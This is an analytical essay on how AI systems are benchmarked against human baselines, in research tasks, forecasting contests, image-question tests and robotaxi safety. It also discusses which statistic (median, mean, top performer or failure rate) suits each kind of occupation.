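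The 24 experts had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read the relevant research for 4 to 16 hours before they started, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

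This baseline is harder to beat than the median expert. The best of *n* randomly chosen experts will, on average, be *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way up the ranking. That is the 67th percentile for two experts, the 75th for three (the average number per task here) and the 91st for ten. The baseline therefore rises as researchers recruit more experts, even if the added experts are no more skilled.

Jaffe and Sherburn express the results as a multiplier. A model with a multiplier of 2 needs half as much computing time as the best expert attempt to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it beat even the best expert attempt. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The older Claude Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, slightly behind the best expert attempt, but it may have been better than the median expert.

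A large margin is again less conclusive than it looks, because the lower end of the interval for Opus 5.5 is not far above 1 and the multiplier often varied enormously between tasks. With only two or three experts per task, one exceptionally good or bad attempt could also shift the baseline a lot. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that the results depend on the skill of their experts, as well as the tasks and computing budget.

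The tasks also make quick progress easier, because every attempt gets a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models roughly halved, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts never tried this version, so it is unclear whether their performance would have dropped as much.

OpenAI's GDPval compares models with experienced professionals from many occupations, and the research organization METR times people with relevant skills on software tasks. Romero and colleagues instead estimate how the whole world population would do.

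### Forecasters and the general public

Some researchers have tested two groups of people on the same questions. For GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from 2023, the groups were specialists in each question's field and skilled people from other fields. This design can show whether a system beats well-educated outsiders but not specialists.

In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI models predict future events, such as whether inflation will rise above a certain level. They compared the models with members of the public and with superforecasters, people who have repeatedly done well in forecasting tournaments. In 2024, both groups answered questions from the same set of 200.

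| | General public | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 39 |
| Recruitment | A paid survey site and Facebook advertisements | Strong forecasting record |
| Time allowed | One hour | Nine days |
| Discussion with others | No | Yes, from about halfway through |
| Average number of forecasts per question | 49 | 8 |
| Brier score | 0.121 | 0.096 |

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all questions, so lower is better. For example, someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that then happens scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

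The best AI model in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. It did about as well as the public but clearly worse than the superforecasters, even though it was given forecasts from prediction markets and similar websites for some of the questions. Without those forecasts, it scored 0.136.

The gap between the two human groups reflects working conditions as well as skill. The superforecasters had much more time, and they could read one another's reasoning and discuss the questions. A member of the public with nine days and thoughtful colleagues would probably have done better than one with an hour. The public group was also not a representative sample of adults, because its members had all responded to online recruitment and completed a long survey.

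Both human scores also come from the median forecast on each question, which is different from the median forecaster's score. Suppose three people forecast three events, all of which happen. Each person gives 20% to a different event and 80% to the other two. Everyone's Brier score is 0.24, the average of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.64. The median forecast is 80% for every event, so the group's score is 0.04. A system with a score of 0.10 would beat all three people but lose to their median forecasts.

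By October 2025, models had clearly overtaken the public at forecasting, but not superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the public's forecast had fallen from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better).

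GPT-4.5's result also depended heavily on other people's forecasts. When its instructions included a market's current forecast, it mostly copied the number, and its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. Comparing those answers with human forecasts therefore partly compares one group of people with another.

When the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the leaderboard, posted the same results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected to comparing a single model with the median of a crowd and suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a group of models with a group of superforecasters. The objection is fair if the question is whether AI can match an individual expert, but the crowd is the more useful benchmark for a company deciding whether to hire a team of forecasters.

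By July 2026 several AI systems had also become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was ahead of the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and other forecasting websites. Many of these systems combine several models and search for up-to-date information, so they are more like a forecasting team than a single model.

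The human forecasts in this comparison still date from 2024. Newer systems have answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on those questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticized the comparison for relying on these old forecasts. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, also objected that the participants had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their views as news comes in. Updating matters because forecasters who can respond to new information should do better. But Karger and colleagues let the superforecasters share their reasoning for about half of the nine days and scored the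 group's median, so the baseline already had some of the advantages of teamwork.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) avoids the problem of old human forecasts by comparing ten professional forecasters from the forecasting website Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems in the same season. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference so small that it could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. Both sides were teams of ten, so the objection to comparing one model with a crowd also does not apply.

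Four professionals still ranked above every individual AI system, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the previous season. The choice of AI systems also mattered, since a team of all 274 systems trailed the professionals by about 12 points. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. The Metaculus results support this for teams, but perhaps not for the very best individuals.

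Neither contest has a baseline for the median person who makes predictions for a living, such as an economist at a bank or an analyst in a government department. Superforecasters and Metaculus professionals are unusually accurate, so they are a harder benchmark than the median worker in such a job. A system that matches them is probably better than that worker at this type of question. This conclusion does not depend on the size of the public sample, which provides little information about either group of experts.

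### Missing baselines and missing details

Many published tests give too little information for readers to tell what their human scores mean. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used a checklist to review 115 human baselines in evaluations of AI models. They concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between human and AI performance. The checklist is also meant to help researchers run and report new baselines.

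Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemistry and biology, developers should state how they recruited their human participants. Developers without a human baseline must explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical. They must also provide another point of comparison, such as expert judgement, and justify using it.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the papers that introduced 101 benchmarks testing whether AI models can answer questions about images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and 28 of those did not say how many people took part. Only one paper gave a time limit for the participants, and only one gave their screen resolution.

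Kang and colleagues measured how much testing conditions affect people's accuracy. They asked people 960 questions about images, most with two possible answers, drawn from ten benchmarks. Average accuracy was 67% when participants saw the image for only 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81% when they read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked.

Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat participants who had only a glimpse of the image, but only 6 beat the same participants when they knew the question and had unlimited time. The drop therefore cannot come from comparing the models with more capable people.

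Kang and colleagues recommend the more generous conditions as a standard because they are closer to how models take these tests. But even these conditions do not show the best that people can do, because participants could not zoom in to find tiny objects in large images. On V\*, a benchmark with many such images, they averaged 61%, compared with a published human score of 99%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Kang and colleagues used only 96 of the benchmark's questions and reduced the number of possible answers. Still, a model that scored 80% would be well above the first human baseline but well below the second.

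## Does beating the median mean the same thing in every occupation?

Beating the median worker is a bigger achievement in some jobs than in others. In some jobs, almost everyone produces similar amounts, so a small lead over the median puts a system ahead of most workers. In others, a few people produce a large share of the output, so a system can beat the median while producing far less than the mean. In jobs that mainly involve avoiding rare failures, the median worker may have no recorded failures, so a system can at best match the median.

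### How much output varies within a job

Output differs more between people in the same job when the work is more complex. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, put the standard deviation of output at about 19% of the average in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in high-complexity jobs. Complexity here means how much information the worker has to process. These figures leave out sales jobs, where output varied considerably more.

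Suppose a system produces 20% more than the average worker. If output is normally distributed, the average and the median are the same, so the system beats the median by 20% in all three kinds of job. In a low-complexity job, where the standard deviation is 19% of average output, this lead is 20 ÷ 19 = 1.05 standard deviations, which puts the system at about the 85th percentile. In a high-complexity job, where the standard deviation is 48% of average output, the lead is 20 ÷ 48 = 0.42 standard deviations, or about the 66th percentile.

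| Job complexity | Percentile of a system that produces 120% of the average | Output of a worker at the 90th percentile, relative to the average | Share of total output from the lower half of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 85th | 124% | 42% |
| Medium | 73rd | 141% | 37% |
| High | 66th | 162% | 31% |

To reach the 90th percentile, a system must therefore produce 24% more than the median worker in a low-complexity job, but 62% more in a high-complexity one. If its output grew each year by 10% of the average worker's output, it would take about two and a half years to get from the median to the 90th percentile in the first job and about six in the second. Someone who saw only the percentiles might think the system was improving more slowly at the complex job.

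The normal distribution is only an approximation here. With a standard deviation of 48% of the average, zero output is about 2.1 standard deviations below the average, so it implies that about 2% of workers produce less than nothing. A few workers may do so, by making mistakes that others have to fix, but output in complex jobs is more likely to have a short lower tail and a long upper one.

### When a few people produce much of the output

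O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, argued that individual performance generally follows a power law, or Pareto distribution, rather than a bell curve. Very high performers are much more common under a power law. They collected 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and measured performance by results such as published papers, award nominations, elections won and goals scored. They fitted both curves to each sample, and the Pareto curve fitted better in 186 of them. Eleven of the twelve exceptions were groups of legislators.

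The largest group consisted of 490,185 researchers in 54 fields. Each had published at least one article in one of their field's top five journals between January 2000 and June 2009. They averaged 1.9 articles, but 65.8% had exactly one. The top 1% produced 10% of the output, and the top 5% produced 26%.

The median researcher in this group therefore published one top-journal article in nine and a half years. A system that published two in that time would beat the median and about two-thirds of the group but barely exceed the average. Researchers at the 99.86th percentile published 25 more articles than the median researcher.

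The benchmark would be lower still, perhaps zero, for a wider group, because the data leave out everyone who published nothing in these journals.

This selection is also a reason to doubt the power law. In *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) argued that the extreme results may come from how O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance. They listed seven conditions that a measure should meet before anyone draws conclusions about the shape of the distribution. For example, it should reflect what workers do and combine several kinds of behaviour. According to Marritt's *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, their main demonstration concerned samples taken only from the upper tail of a normal distribution.

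Such samples mislead because even normally distributed ability looks skewed when only the top of the distribution is sampled. Suppose that research ability is normally distributed and only the top 10% of researchers ever publish in a leading journal. Most of them would be just above the cutoff and a few far above it, so about 60% would have less ability than the group's average, which is not far from the 65.8% in the data.

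However, selection cannot explain the most prolific authors. Of 25,006 agriculture researchers, 460 published ten or more articles, while O'Boyle and Aguinis calculated that a normal distribution would produce about 35. The top slice of a bell curve with the same average would also include a few dozen such researchers at most. But the count gives every co-author full credit, so the head of a large laboratory could get credit for articles that other people mostly wrote. It also includes both professors who worked throughout the period and students who published once and left research.

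Career totals create a similar problem in sport, because someone who plays for fifteen years will outscore someone who plays for one. O'Boyle and Aguinis therefore repeated the comparison within single teams and seasons. The Pareto curve still fitted better in 84 of 94 cases, although each team had only 9 to 30 athletes.

The Pareto curve fit the researchers' article counts far better than the normal curve did, but still poorly. Its average misfit score was 23,888, compared with about 44 trillion for the normal curve. A curve that truly described the data would have a score close to the number of categories being compared, which for article counts is far below 23,888. Later work has focused less on which of two curves fits better and more on how heavy the upper tail is.

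O'Boyle and Aguinis accept that the normal distribution may suit farm, factory and construction work, where quotas, assembly lines and pressure from coworkers can keep output close to the average. They also left out jobs measured only by supervisors' ratings, since employers often tell supervisors to rate along a bell curve.

Marritt thinks the dispute is harder to resolve than either side admits. But for comparisons with AI, the exact curve matters less than the median being well below the mean in some occupations. The evidence for such a gap is strong in research and entertainment, at least by these measures, and weak for most other jobs.

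### What "better than the median researcher" would mean

In an imaginary occupation where output follows a Pareto distribution, every worker produces at least one unit, and the share who produce more than *x* units is (1/*x*)^1.5. A lower exponent would make output more unequal.

The median output is 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.59 units. The mean of a Pareto distribution with exponent *a* and a minimum of one is *a*/(*a* − 1), which here is 1.5/0.5 = 3 units. The median worker therefore produces 53% of the mean, and a system would have to reach about the 81st percentile of workers to match the mean.

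The most productive share *p* of workers produces a share *p*^(1 − 1/*a*) of the total, which in this case is the cube root of *p*. The top half therefore produces 79% of all output and the lower half 21%. The top 1% produces 22%, slightly more than the entire lower half. (The real researchers were less unequal than this, since their top 1% produced 10%.)

A system that produces 120% of the average is at the 85th percentile in this occupation, as it was in the low-complexity job. But a worker at the 99th percentile produces only 1.2 times as much as the system in the low-complexity job, and six times as much in this one. Two systems can therefore have the same percentile and the same lead over the average but differ greatly in how close they are to the best workers.

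"Better than the median researcher" is a modest claim if a small group of researchers produces most of what the field values. Its practical importance depends partly on whether a hundred ordinary results are worth as much as one excellent one. If they are, an employer could run many cheap copies of a median-level system and produce more value than the best researcher. But extra copies may not help much if the value lies in discoveries that the median researcher would never make.

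Heavy tails also make small human baselines unreliable. If we chose twelve people at random from the imaginary occupation, the chance that none came from the top 1% would be 0.99^12, or about 89%. The sample's average will usually be too low, and occasionally far too high because it includes someone from the top 1%. The sample's median is much steadier, but it doesn't reflect the output of the people who contribute most to the total.

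### When the median worker never fails

Police in the United States recorded 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles of driving in 2022, according to the safety page of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year has about a 4% chance of a recorded crash each year. Many minor crashes are never reported to the police, but even if the true rate were three times as high, nearly nine drivers in ten would finish the year without a crash. The median driver therefore has no crashes in a year. On this measure, a perfect system could only tie with the median driver, and a dangerous system could also tie if it happened not to crash that year.

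Crash rates over many miles solve this problem, but a rate for a whole population is a mean, and the worst drivers raise it. Suppose 90 drivers in 100 average 2 crashes per million miles, while the other 10, who drink or speed, average 15. If everyone drives the same distance, the overall rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 15 = 3.3. A system with a rate of 2.5 would crash 24% less often than the average but still be more dangerous than 90% of drivers.

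A sober, attentive driver would be a stricter benchmark. Waymo has used one in its research on avoiding collisions, but cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Its published benchmark rates instead cover all human drivers in the areas where its cars operate.

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. They also had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. To match these rates, a typical careful driver would have to be several times safer than the average.

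Waymo has an interest in these results, but independent researchers also found a large reduction. *Rise of the machines*, a 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

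Human benchmarks vary so much between cities that a single percentage for "human drivers" hides large local differences. Waymo's injury-crash rate is slightly higher in San Francisco (0.67) than in Phoenix (0.56), but its reduction relative to human drivers is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%) because the human benchmark is more than three times as high there. The IIHS results show the opposite pattern, with a 35% reduction in San Francisco and 76% in Phoenix, as reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The two sets of figures count different kinds of crashes, which may explain some of the difference.

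Limiting the comparison to newer human-driven cars makes little difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than those from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

### Drivers who do it for a living

Taxi and ride-hail drivers are the closest equivalent of the median worker for a robotaxi, because it takes over their work. Waymo says no public data allow a comparison with these drivers across a wide range of crash types. The best-known benchmark comes from San Francisco, where researchers recorded 5.6 million miles of ride-hail driving between 2016 and 2018. *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*, published by Cruise, a robotaxi company that helped run the study, reports 64.9 crashes per million miles.

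This figure is about twenty times the national rate, but ride-hail drivers are not necessarily twenty times as dangerous. The study used instruments in the cars and counted even minor crashes, while national figures include only crashes that the police recorded. City streets also have more crashes than motorways. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023), from the University of Michigan institute that led the research, explains that national data could not provide a fair benchmark because they do not break down miles driven by type of location.

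| Human drivers | Crashes counted | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US drivers, 2022 | Recorded by police | 3.3 | Not comparable |
| Drivers in the areas IIHS studied | Police-reportable | 4.06 | 1.28 |
| Drivers in all Waymo's areas | Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 |
| Drivers in San Francisco | Any reported injury | 6.71 | 0.67 |
| San Francisco ride-hail drivers, 2016–2018 | All, including minor | 64.9 | Not comparable |
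| San Francisco ride-hail drivers, 2016–2018 | Meaningful risk of injury | 11.76 | Not comparable |

Cruise's figure in the last row is not directly comparable with Waymo's 0.67, because Cruise counted crashes that could have injured someone, whether or not they did. Cruise's figure is also based on only 66 crashes.

A more recent attempt to use professional drivers failed. In July 2026 Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* announced a report, written with a transport research programme at Hunter College, on how robotaxis might affect the city. It claimed that New York's for-hire drivers were 14 times safer than the average driver there, and that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was one and a half times theirs. The researchers later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data and definitions, according to an editor's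 note on Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*

An opinion article in City Journal identified the likely cause. For all drivers, "serious injury" included concussions and fractures. For taxi and ride-hail drivers, it meant an injury that threatened life or was likely to cause long-term disability. As a result, the data included about 13 serious crashes for every fatal one among all vehicles, but nearly equal numbers of each among for-hire vehicles. The supposed safety advantage of professional drivers came largely from this difference in definitions.

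The crash counts were also too small. Waymo had three serious crashes, the for-hire drivers had 16 over a much greater distance, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) recounts that in one of Waymo's three, a speeding human driver hit a line of cars at a red light and pushed one of them into an empty, stationary Waymo. Three crashes are enough to show that Waymo is well below a benchmark of 58, but not to settle a close comparison with a group that seldom has such crashes.

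Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* argues that regulators should compare robotaxis with for-hire drivers. That is reasonable if robotaxis mainly replace taxis, but if robotaxis mainly replace private car trips, all drivers would be the better benchmark. But no reliable data show that professional drivers are much safer than other drivers.

Measuring rare failures also takes a lot of evidence. Where Waymo operates, the human benchmark for crashes that kill or seriously injure someone is 0.21 per million miles. A new system would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower. A person driving 12,000 miles a year would need almost 1,200 years to cover that distance. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately.

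### Choosing a statistic

| Statistic | When it is most useful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Workers produce similar amounts, or the question is about a typical worker | Packing goods |
| Mean | Output varies widely and the total matters | Sales |
| Top performer | One excellent result is worth more than many ordinary ones | Scientific research |
| Failure rate | Nearly everyone succeeds nearly all the time, and failures are costly | Driving |

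The choice between the median and the mean matters most when an employer replaces a whole team. If sales followed the Pareto example, ten copies of a system that matched the median salesperson would on average sell 47% less than the ten people they replaced. But a customer choosing one salesperson at random would still have an even chance of getting someone no better than the system.

The best performer is a suitable benchmark for research, but that person's score depends on how many people the researchers test, and *TasteVal* used small groups of experts. A fixed point such as the 99th percentile would avoid this problem, but estimating it takes hundreds of people.

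In many jobs, comparing AI with human workers requires more than one statistic. A hospital comparing a surgical robot with its surgeons could use the mean number of operations completed per week, but it would need the rate of deaths and serious complications to judge safety. A robot that completed far more operations than the median surgeon could still be too unsafe to use.

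## If a system beats the median on every task, does it beat the median worker?

A system can beat the median on every task and still do worse than the median worker. Suppose a firm has three accountants, each of whom scores 100 on a different one of three tasks and 40 on the other two. The median score on every task is 40, but each accountant averages 60. A system that scores 50 on every task beats all three medians, but its average is lower than every accountant's.

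This happens because the scores are lopsided: the mean on each task (60) is well above the median. If workers' scores follow a normal distribution, a system that beats the median on every task also has a higher average than the median worker, and its average often ranks higher among workers than its scores on the individual tasks do. But averaging is only one way to combine tasks. In some jobs one badly done task ruins the result, and in others a few tasks matter far more than the rest.

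### Averaging the tasks

Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks, and workers' scores on each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A system at the 60th percentile on every task scores 0.253 on each, so its average is also 0.253. How that average ranks among workers depends on how much the workers' averages vary.

The variance of the sum of ten scores is the sum of their variances, each equal to 1, plus a contribution from every ordered pair of different tasks. Each of these 10 × 9 = 90 pairs contributes ρ, the correlation between workers' scores on two tasks. Dividing the sum by 10 divides its variance by 10², so the variance of the average is (10 + 90ρ)/100. For *n* tasks it is (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*.

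If skill at one task is unrelated to skill at another (ρ = 0), the variance is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.316. The system is then 0.253 ÷ 0.316 = 0.80 standard deviations above the median worker, at about the 79th percentile. If ρ is 0.5, the variance is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.742, so the system is only 0.34 standard deviations above the median, at about the 63rd percentile.

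The system's rank rises because most workers are good at some tasks and bad at others, so their average scores are close to the middle. The system has a small lead on every task and no weak task to cancel it. By the same arithmetic, a system at the 40th percentile on ten unrelated tasks would fall to the 21st overall. The effect is limited when skills are related. If the correlation between skills were 0.5, the first system would never rise above the 64th percentile, however many tasks the job had.

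An average can also hide serious weaknesses. With the same correlation of 0.5, a system at the 90th percentile on seven of ten tasks and the 10th on the other three would have an average at about the 76th percentile, even though 90% of workers would do better on each of those three tasks.

### Above the median on everything

Few workers beat the median on every task. If skill at one task is unrelated to skill at the others, a worker has a one-half chance of beating the median on each task, and a (1/2)¹⁰ chance, or about 0.1%, of beating it on all of ten tasks. For the 28 tasks that O*NET lists for bookkeeping clerks, the chance would be about 1 in 268 million.

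With a correlation of 0.5, the share is much larger, at 1 in 11 for ten tasks. To see why, suppose each worker has a general skill *G* and a separate knack for each task, all drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The worker's score on a task is *G* plus the knack for that task, divided by √2 to keep the standard deviation at 1. Scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, because half the variance of each comes from *G*.

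A worker is above the median on a task when their knack for it is greater than −*G*. Since the normal distribution is symmetric, −*G* is in effect an eleventh draw from the same distribution as the ten knacks. The worker beats the median on all ten tasks only if −*G* is the lowest of the eleven draws. Each draw is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance is 1 in 11.

| Correlation between task skills | Overall rank of a system at the 60th percentile on each of ten tasks | Share of workers above the median on all ten |
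|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79th percentile | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 68th percentile | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 63rd percentile | 9.1% |
| 1 | 60th percentile | 50% |

The last column shows that requiring a system to beat the median on every task before calling it "as good as the median worker" sets a standard that almost no worker meets. A system that beats the median on ten unrelated tasks is still not necessarily better than 99.9% of workers. Many workers have higher averages because they are excellent at some tasks and slightly below the median at others.

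The US Air Force ran into a related problem when it designed clothing and equipment for an average man. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, took ten body measurements of 4,063 flying personnel. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, which usually covered between a quarter and a third of the men. 1,055 men were of average height. Of those, 302 also had an average chest circumference, and 143 of the 302 had average sleeve length as well. The remaining seven measurements reduced the number to 73, 28, 12, 6, 3, 2 and finally 0.

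Body measurements are related. Tall men, for example, tend to have long arms. Daniels found 28 men who were average on the first five measurements, but the shares he reported for each measurement imply that there would have been only about 6 if the measurements were unrelated. Still, nobody was average on all ten. If the measurements were unrelated, he would have needed a sample of about 350,000 to expect one such man.

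Daniels was looking for men near the middle, which is harder than finding men above it, because very tall men are also ruled out. His result is therefore more relevant to what "the median worker" means than to how rare it is to beat the median on every task. An occupation may have no worker who is close to the median on every task. The median worker is whoever ranks in the middle after we combine each worker's task scores, and who that is can depend on how we combine them.

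### How closely are task skills related?

These results depend heavily on the correlation between tasks, but few studies have measured it among people who do the same job. *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* (Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues, 2021) tested 18 practising anesthesiologists on two simulated emergencies each, such as a toxic reaction to a local anesthetic or hidden bleeding during surgery. Two trained raters scored each performance. Doctors' scores on the two emergencies correlated at 0.21 for behaviour, such as communication and teamwork, and 0.22 for technical performance.

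If 0.2 is typical, an all-round median performer is rare and the second row of the table applies. But with 18 volunteers, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.21 runs from about −0.3 to 0.6. The raters also disagreed somewhat, which lowers the measured correlations, and correcting for this would raise the two figures to about 0.26 and 0.30. Luck in a single attempt probably lowers the measured correlations too, and performance may be more closely correlated across routine tasks than across emergencies.

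Low correlations make the median worker hard to identify. Sinz and colleagues estimated that ranking these doctors with minimally acceptable reliability would take more than 20 scenarios with two raters each, and that adding raters instead of scenarios would help little. A baseline that tests people on two or three tasks may identify the median performer on those tasks, but it is weak evidence of who the median worker in the profession is.

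The correlation between skills also depends on where researchers recruit. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) uses a two-task model to show that this correlation can differ between a firm and the wider population, because workers sort into firms by skill. If a firm can attract only accountants whose scores on two tasks add up to about 120, someone there who scores 80 on one task must score about 40 on the other. The correlation within the firm is then negative, even if accountants who are good at one task are generally good at the other. A baseline drawn from one employer could therefore make an evenly skilled system look unusually good.

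### When one bad task spoils the job

Averaging assumes that good work on one task makes up for bad work on another, which isn't true in a weakest-link job. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) contains the best-known model of such work. It is named after the seals in the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components but exploded because one kind failed.

In Kremer's model, a worker's skill at a task, *q*, is the expected share of the product's maximum value that remains after the worker does the task. A *q* of 0.95 could mean that the worker has a 95% chance of doing the task perfectly and a 5% chance of making the product worthless, or that the worker always takes 5% off its value. Expected output is proportional to all the *q*s multiplied together. Extra workers cannot make up for low skill, so a restaurant cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre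 ones.

If a job consists of ten tasks and a worker succeeds at each 90% of the time, the worker completes 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of jobs without an error, assuming mistakes on different tasks are independent. A system that always succeeds on nine of the tasks but only 20% of the time on the tenth has a higher average success rate, 92%, but completes only 20% of jobs. It would need a success rate of 35% on its weak task to match the worker.

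Multiplying success rates also magnifies small differences. A worker who succeeds 95% of the time on each task completes 60% of ten-task jobs, compared with 35% for one who succeeds 90% of the time. Kremer used this to help explain how modest differences in skill could lead to enormous differences in pay and productivity between countries. Similarly, an AI system's lead of a few points on every task can become a large lead on the whole job.

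These figures depend on mistakes being independent. If all the worker's mistakes fell on the same days, the worker could complete up to 90% of jobs with the same success rate on each task. Testing each task separately cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers who want to know how often a system finishes a weakest-link job have to test it on the whole job.

It also matters whether anyone notices a failure before the next task begins. Kremer describes a version in which workers discard defective items along the way, as when Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if his assistants' work on the rest was acceptable. Suppose each failure means starting again from the first task. If the system's weak task comes first, the system needs five attempts on average to complete it and then does the other nine tasks once, for a total of 14 tasks per finished job. If the weak task comes last, the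 system does all ten tasks five times on average, for a total of 50. The human worker needs about 19. Moving the weak task from first to last therefore makes the system much less efficient than the worker instead of more efficient, even though its success rates are the same.

### Choosing the weights

Most jobs lie somewhere between these extremes, and some tasks matter more than others. The weight given to each task can reverse a comparison between occupations. In the invented example below, a system attempts two tasks from each of two occupations.

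| Occupation | Task | System's score | Share of working time | Share of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerk | Recording transactions | 90 | 80% | 40% |
| Bookkeeping clerk | Tracing errors | 40 | 20% | 60% |
| Paralegal | Searching documents | 80 | 50% | 50% |
| Paralegal | Drafting letters | 60 | 50% | 50% |

When tasks are weighted by time, the system scores 80 as a bookkeeping clerk (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40) and 70 as a paralegal. If they are weighted by importance instead, its clerk score falls to 60 and its paralegal score stays at 70. The same test results therefore put the clerk score higher under the first weighting and the paralegal score higher under the second.

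Weighting tasks by time is more natural for estimating how many hours of work a system could save, while weighting them by importance is better for judging whether a client would be satisfied with the result. If a missed error makes the accounts useless, neither average is suitable, because doing other tasks well can't make up for failing to trace errors.

O*NET's lists do not establish how much each task should count. Its importance ratings do not measure hours, and a task rated 4 does not necessarily contribute twice as much value as one rated 2. To estimate how much working time each task takes, Bouquet, Piergiovanni Bagnoli and Sheffi (2026), in *Estimating the task content of work*, had to build a statistical model from O*NET's profiles and employment data. Giving every task equal weight is not neutral either, because general office duties would then count as much as reconciling bank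 records, and splitting payroll into three entries would triple its weight.

*Putting Tasks to the Test* (Autor and Handel, 2013) explains why wages are a poor guide to what each task is worth. In its model, the logarithm of a worker's output is a constant for the occupation, plus the sum of λₖ*f*ₖ over all tasks, plus a term for the individual worker. Here *f*ₖ is the worker's skill at task *k*, and λₖ is the value of that skill, which differs between occupations. Workers choose the occupation that pays best for their whole set of skills, so they may not get the highest possible price for any single skill.

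A simple comparison of wages can be badly misleading. Suppose physical skill raises output in every occupation, but most in occupations where analytical skill is worth little. People who do a lot of physical work could then earn less on average, which would make the value of physical skill look negative even though it is positive in every occupation.

### Different tasks under the same job title

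Using a single set of weights for an occupation also means assuming that everyone in it does much the same work. Autor and Handel tested this assumption with a survey in which American workers answered questions about their own jobs, including how much time they spent on physical or repetitive tasks, how often they used mathematics, and how long the documents they read were. The main analysis covered 1,333 people in 241 detailed occupations.

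The correlation between a worker's occupation and these measures ranged from 0.60 to 0.79. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variance that occupation accounted for, 36% to 62%. The other 38% to 64% was among people with the same occupation. Occupation's true share may be lower, because with only five or six people per occupation, random answers would have made it appear to account for about 18% of the variance. Careless or inconsistent answers would have had the opposite effect, making people in the same job look more different than they are.

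However, workers' own tasks helped predict their pay even after Autor and Handel accounted for the typical tasks in their occupation, so the differences were not just noise. O*NET cannot capture this variation because it describes occupations, not individual workers.

The median worker on a single task is therefore another ambiguous benchmark. If only 40% of bookkeeping clerks process payroll, the median of all clerks on a payroll test may be someone who has never done it at work, while the median among the 40% does it every month. A system tested on 28 tasks could beat the median of all clerks on each of them, but lose on every task to the clerks who do that task. Most clerks might then be better than the system at their own jobs.

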